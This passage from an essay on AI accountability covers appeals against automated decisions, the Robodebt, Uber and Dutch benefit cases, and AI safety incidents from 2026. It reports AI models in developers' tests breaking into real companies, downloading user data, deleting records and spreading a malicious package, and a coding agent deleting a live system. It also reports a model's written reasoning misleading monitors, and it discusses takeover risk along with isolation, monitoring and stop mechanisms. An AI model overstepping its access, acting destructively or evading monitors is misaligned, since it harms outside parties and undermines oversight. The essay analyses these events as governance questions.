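| Share of complaints that succeed | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong removals that stay in place | 10,000 | 42,000 |

The platform with the much lower reversal rate corrects five times as many mistakes. In practice, reviewers also make errors, and a platform may restore a post because the user supplied context, or because contesting the appeal would cost more than restoring the post. Outside bodies' figures can also include default rulings. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, ruled for the user in more than three quarters of the roughly 1,500 decisions covered by its first transparency report, but many of those were default rulings, made because the platform had not supplied the disputed content.

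These complaints correct many individual decisions, far more than any court could. Their effect on the moderation software is harder to see. The DSA requires a platform to reverse a decision when a complaint shows it was unfounded, but not to retrain the classifier that made it. Separately, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the wider risks of their systems and undergo audits. An auditor could learn more from a breakdown of reversals by rule, language and software version than from the overall rate. If the reversal rate for one kind of post stayed at 40% for two years, the platform would be repeatedly correcting the same mistake without fixing its cause.

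### People who do not know that there was a decision to challenge

Many people affected by AI get no notice like the one a user gets when a post is removed. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a September report by the UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concluded that people are often unaware that AI is being used in a way that affects them and their rights. Its examples of harmful uses include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and profiling of prisoners that falls disproportionately on Black and minority ethnic people. The committee took evidence in ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, but its finding about awareness rests on witnesses' testimony and doesn't measure how many people are unaware.

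In a Dutch survey reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five people were unaware that they can legally ask for a human to step in when software decides something about them. People may know that software made a decision and still not know they can ask a person about it.

Either kind of ignorance makes the system, as well as the original decision, less likely to be corrected. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects 1,000 people over two years, 400 of them learn that software was involved, and one in 20 of those complains. If five regional offices handle the 20 complaints, each office receives an average of one every six months. Staff at any one office would have little reason to suspect a pattern, even if every complaint succeeded.

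The Committee also heard that complaints may not lead to redress because no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. This makes the system harder to correct, since an employer can reconsider one applicant but usually can't alter software it rents. The Committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its 20 recommendations would require due diligence from developers as well as deployers, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline has passed without any commitments.

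### What it took to change the whole system

| | Early challenges | What the challengers got | Change to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A collective complaint in 2020 | A compensation suit still in preparation in August 2026 | Violations stopped, in a case covering incidents up to 2022 |
| Robodebt | Tribunal appeals from 2016 | Some debts set aside, one at a time | Averaging alone no longer enough from November 2019 |
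| Dutch childcare benefits | Objections and appeals in the mid-2010s | Mostly defeats | All-or-nothing rule abandoned in October 2019 |

Correcting Robodebt took about three years after the first tribunal rulings, and correcting the Dutch rule took longer. Those delays seriously weaken the claim that accountability can replace foresight, because an organisation can take on hundreds of thousands of new cases in that time.

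The Ligue des droits de l'Homme brought together the French drivers' complaints in the Uber case, and González Pérez did the same in the childcare benefits case for families who might otherwise each have thought they had lost a receipt. The Robodebt tribunal rulings stayed separate, so the department could treat each defeat as specific to one case. Combining complaints also makes it easier to find out how a system works, because 171 drivers with the same experience are better evidence of an automatic rule than one driver.

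The complaints also had to reach a body whose decision applied beyond the person complaining. The Dutch authority could rule on Uber's practice as a whole, and the Council of State could change the rule for every parent. The Australian tribunal reached the right answer years before the Federal Court case, but its rulings did not bind the department in other people's cases. An organisation can also prevent a general ruling by giving one claimant everything she asks for, as happened in Masterton's suit. The settlement was a proper remedy for her but did not change anyone else's position.

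Publicity achieved some of what formal powers did not. The Dutch ombudsman could only make recommendations, and the rule did not change for more than two years, but journalists and members of parliament could use the ombudsman's report. Such pressure is unreliable because it depends on a reporter taking an interest, and Robodebt continued for almost three years despite it.

These cases are famous because correction failed for so long. An organisation that fixes a fault soon after the first complaints doesn't face a royal commission, so the record of scandals probably makes complaints look less effective than they usually are. The record also omits systems whose faults nobody has noticed, and including those would make complaints look less effective.

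Several of the Australian inquiry's recommendations are meant to make individual wins lead to fixes in the wider system, which had not been happening. According to The Canberra Times, these include a way to bring tribunal cases that raise significant legal and policy issues to the department's attention, and a system for publishing social security decisions. The bank could similarly sort successful complaints by cause. If the caterer won because her file listed a debt she had paid, the bank can correct the file and check whether the company that supplied the entry made the same mistake for others. If she won because the model underestimates people like her, the bank should re-examine everyone it refused on the same basis, including those who never complained.

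## Whether accountability can reach general-purpose models and agents

The caterer, the suspended Uber drivers and the people who received Robodebt letters all knew that something had happened to them. Accountability to affected people takes this for granted, along with several other things. It presupposes:

- a decision that somebody can point to
- an affected person who knows about it and whom the organisation can find
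- a harm that somebody can still repair
- a body that has to answer for the system and is able to change it

A chatbot's mistake can meet all these conditions. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes the case of Jake Moffatt, who relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded him C$812. Medsker and Virmani think he could win because he had a discrete loss with one cause and a competent tribunal, a combination they consider rare.

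It is rarer still with AI agents. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect in a cloud service, deleted the live system and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Narrower permissions might well have prevented the outage, but Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no way to interrupt the agent. The customers had never dealt with the agent or the engineer.

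### Companies that had not noticed

In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests by the models' developers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also mentions disclosures by other companies.

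All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside supplier, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January, after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
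- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into a company that had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

A decision like the bank's refusal is hard to find here. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody at Anthropic chose the real targets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise notes that nobody had instructed its models to target Hugging Face. But people decided to run the tests, and to run them without watching the logs in real time. A developer can answer for those decisions even if it can't explain each step the model took.

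The victims were also hard to find. Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs to identify the first three incidents, and the two companies it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. The security company had no part in the exercise and became a victim because it happened to install the package.

Most of the damage seems repairable. A company can change its passwords and restore deleted records if it has a backup, but nobody can undo the copying of its users' data.

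Several organizations could have been held accountable. Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular built the environment, and neither knew that the connection was open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute was running the test and had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes for its own three incidents "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is roughly what Kiener hopes somebody will do when too many people are answerable for the same harm.

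### Who received an account

Anthropic began notifying the first three companies on 27 July, four days after its review began, and told the public three days later. By September it had notified all the affected parties. Anthropic acted quickly once it knew, but it did not find the January incident until August, so for about seven months those victims had no reason to ask questions. The July report mentions notices to organisations but none to the people whose data Opus 4.7 had downloaded. Those people would presumably have to hear from the company that lost their data.

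Anthropic's account of the incidents also changed. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It then reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model tended to carry on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and that it should not have relied on the model's written reasoning to describe what the model believed. Experiments with planted hints had already shown how much such text can leave out. Anyone who took the July explanation as final was misinformed, although Anthropic gave it in good faith and published the correction itself.

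Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began. It has since added monitoring, hardened its test environments and set requirements for suppliers. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, so it has only a hypothesis about what produced the improvement.

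A rival's disclosure prompted the first search, and none of these changes began with a victim's complaint. This suggests that publicity can lead developers to improve, but it doesn't support the idea that they improve because the people they harm confront them.

Developers still largely decide for themselves how to disclose safety incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI now intends to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties generally follow a slower schedule. There may be good security reasons for the delay, but the public may wait longest to learn about incidents that involved outsiders.

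In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI supports a legal duty for developers to give affected parties prompt written notice if their model gets past another organisation's security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. Notice would then no longer depend on a developer's goodwill. The duty would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but probably not an outage like Kiro's, in which the agent had permission to use the system it deleted. Victims would also learn from a notice only that there is something to ask about, and someone would still have to answer their questions.

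### When nobody is left to ask

Supporters of technical work can agree that victims should get better notices and still think this misses the main danger. Every failure so far has left somebody to complain, investigate and sue, but the worst failures might leave nobody to do so.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people are as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. He puts the chance at about even if development continues as fast as possible.

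If he is right about what a takeover would involve, the case for putting control first is fairly short:

1. Accountability after the fact corrects a system when somebody notices a harm and demands an answer.
2. This works only while people have the power to demand an answer and the developer has the power to change the system.
3. A takeover would remove both powers.
4. People therefore can't learn from the first such failure, and need control before it happens.

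Accountability might fail even earlier. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's concern that an AI system could hide its role in a crisis. Ordinary people would then not know whether to blame the AI, a government or a technology company, and a court or parliament in the same position would not know whom to question.

The argument covers fewer harms than the word "irreversible" suggests. If a patient dies after a wrong diagnosis, nobody can repair the harm to him, but his relatives can demand reasons and the hospital can withdraw the system. Accountability stops working altogether only when a failure disables the people who would respond to it. There is no second attempt after such a failure, and even a small yearly risk of one accumulates. A 2% chance each year comes to about 18% over ten years.

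In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano puts the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. His figures are judgements, with no record of past takeovers to check them against. Someone who thinks both numbers are far too high can still accept the argument, because it depends on what would be lost and not on any particular probability.

It is less clear that anyone can supply the control that should come first. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If so, putting control first means that developers have to wait. They have commercial reasons not to, so somebody else needs the power to make them wait, or at least to make them justify going ahead. That requires institutions from the start, even though the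 argument seemed to put them second. Christiano also worries about immature governance, because the people in charge may not notice that things are going wrong.

### Reasons given before the harm

Defenders of accountability can reply that it can begin before anyone is harmed. Bovens does not count consultation before a launch as accountability, but starting a risky training run is already an act, and the developer can have a duty to give reasons for it as soon as the run begins.

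In May, OpenAI (2026) released a governance framework that explains how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. Outsiders can later compare what the company did with what it promised.

A *safety case* is a more demanding requirement: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because new abilities bring new and complicated behaviour.

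OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards that such an argument could use. The company relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it. A safety review has to approve each move from research to use by staff, and from there to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. A simplified safety case for a training run might go like this:

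| Claim | Evidence that OpenAI could offer | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the internet | Three layers of isolation, which OpenAI's strongest models try to breach in tests | Will the layers hold against the next, more capable model? |
| If it does, monitors will notice | Monitors took under 15 minutes in September to detect an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot | How many other cases have they missed? |
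| The company can stop it in time | A central system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | How long does it take somebody to give the order? |

The September incident partly answers the last question. A person started to review the alert three minutes after the monitors raised it, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The job now stops automatically when a monitor detects internet access, which removes that delay but still depends on the monitor detecting the access. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. The company found and fixed these weaknesses without anyone outside it having to suffer serious harm first, so accountability worked early here, though only within one company.

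Outside review would let people other than the developer ask the questions. METR, an independent AI evaluator, and Redwood Research each published a report on the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI brings in outside testers mainly before a public release, and the model most involved in that incident was a research model that it did not plan to release. A review tied to public release would not have covered that model, so reviewers also need access during training.

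### Liability to strangers

A developer may also take more care if it expects to pay for the harm its models do. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the US House of Representatives, goes further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and put government evaluators inside the companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

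The liability rule fits the 2026 incidents well because the security company had no contract with Anthropic and Anthropic did not intend to harm it. A rule about unintended actions would also avoid Matthias's responsibility gap, because a company can owe compensation without deserving blame.

Liability depends on the duty to notify victims, because people who don't know about a break-in can't sue over it. It is also limited by how much a company can pay. If a $50 million precaution lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents an expected $100 million of harm and is worth buying. But if the company could pay at most $20 billion, the precaution saves it only $20 million in expected damages, so a company that looked only at its own costs would skip it. After an AI takeover, there might be no court to order payment. Liability is therefore a good response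 to incidents like those of 2026 but a poor one to the danger Christiano warns about, for which the power to block a model matters much more.

The draft is also not law, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months, half of the three years in Christiano's warning.

### Whether the public stands in for the victims

Most of these accounts go to regulators, auditors or the general public. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' own policies, uses "accountability" to mean internal and external oversight meant to encourage a company to carry out its policy properly. By that definition, a company could be fully accountable without speaking to anyone its model had harmed.

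For a risk like takeover, this matters less than it seems. Everybody is affected, nobody has yet suffered the harm, and eight billion people can't each question a developer. Having a regulator question the developer for them is probably the closest thing to the developer answering to them directly, provided that they can question the regulator in turn. Parts of a safety case may have to stay secret because they describe where the defences are weak. The regulator could examine those parts in private, as European authorities and courts do with trade secrets.

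A bigger problem is that the people affected may live outside the regulator's country. A US regulator answers to American voters, but the customers who lost service because of Kiro were in China. Lehane accepts that failures could have consequences far beyond the country where a company develops its model, and calls for compatible international standards. Such standards would help people abroad only if somebody who represents them can also ask questions.

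When a model has already harmed particular people, a public report is a poor substitute for answering their questions. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked may want to know whether Anthropic still has copies of its users' data and who has seen them. A regulator concerned with catastrophic risk might not think to ask this. Victims need either a named person they can question or a regulator that must pass on their questions and report the replies.

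### Evidence that somebody may question

A safety case is only as good as its evidence, which has to come from technical work. Suppose a model starts to do something harmful in one run in ten, and a monitor misses one harmful run in ten. If the two failures are independent, harm gets through in one run in a hundred. If whatever misleads the model also misleads the monitor, the figure could be as high as one in ten. This can happen. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning misled them into treating the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour reliably. A regulator without engineers, however good its lawyers, could not have learned either fact from the documents.

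Technical evidence improves when outsiders are entitled to see it. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, and its staff came across the overlooked transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Claude may share the failing it was looking for, so it is reasonable to ask how far its review can be trusted, and an outside investigator is better placed to pursue that question than Anthropic's own staff.

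Such investigators mostly depend on the developer's consent. The White House's AI task force, SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but an auditor hired by the developer may be reluctant to risk losing the client. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and METR can extend it only if Anthropic agrees. Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.
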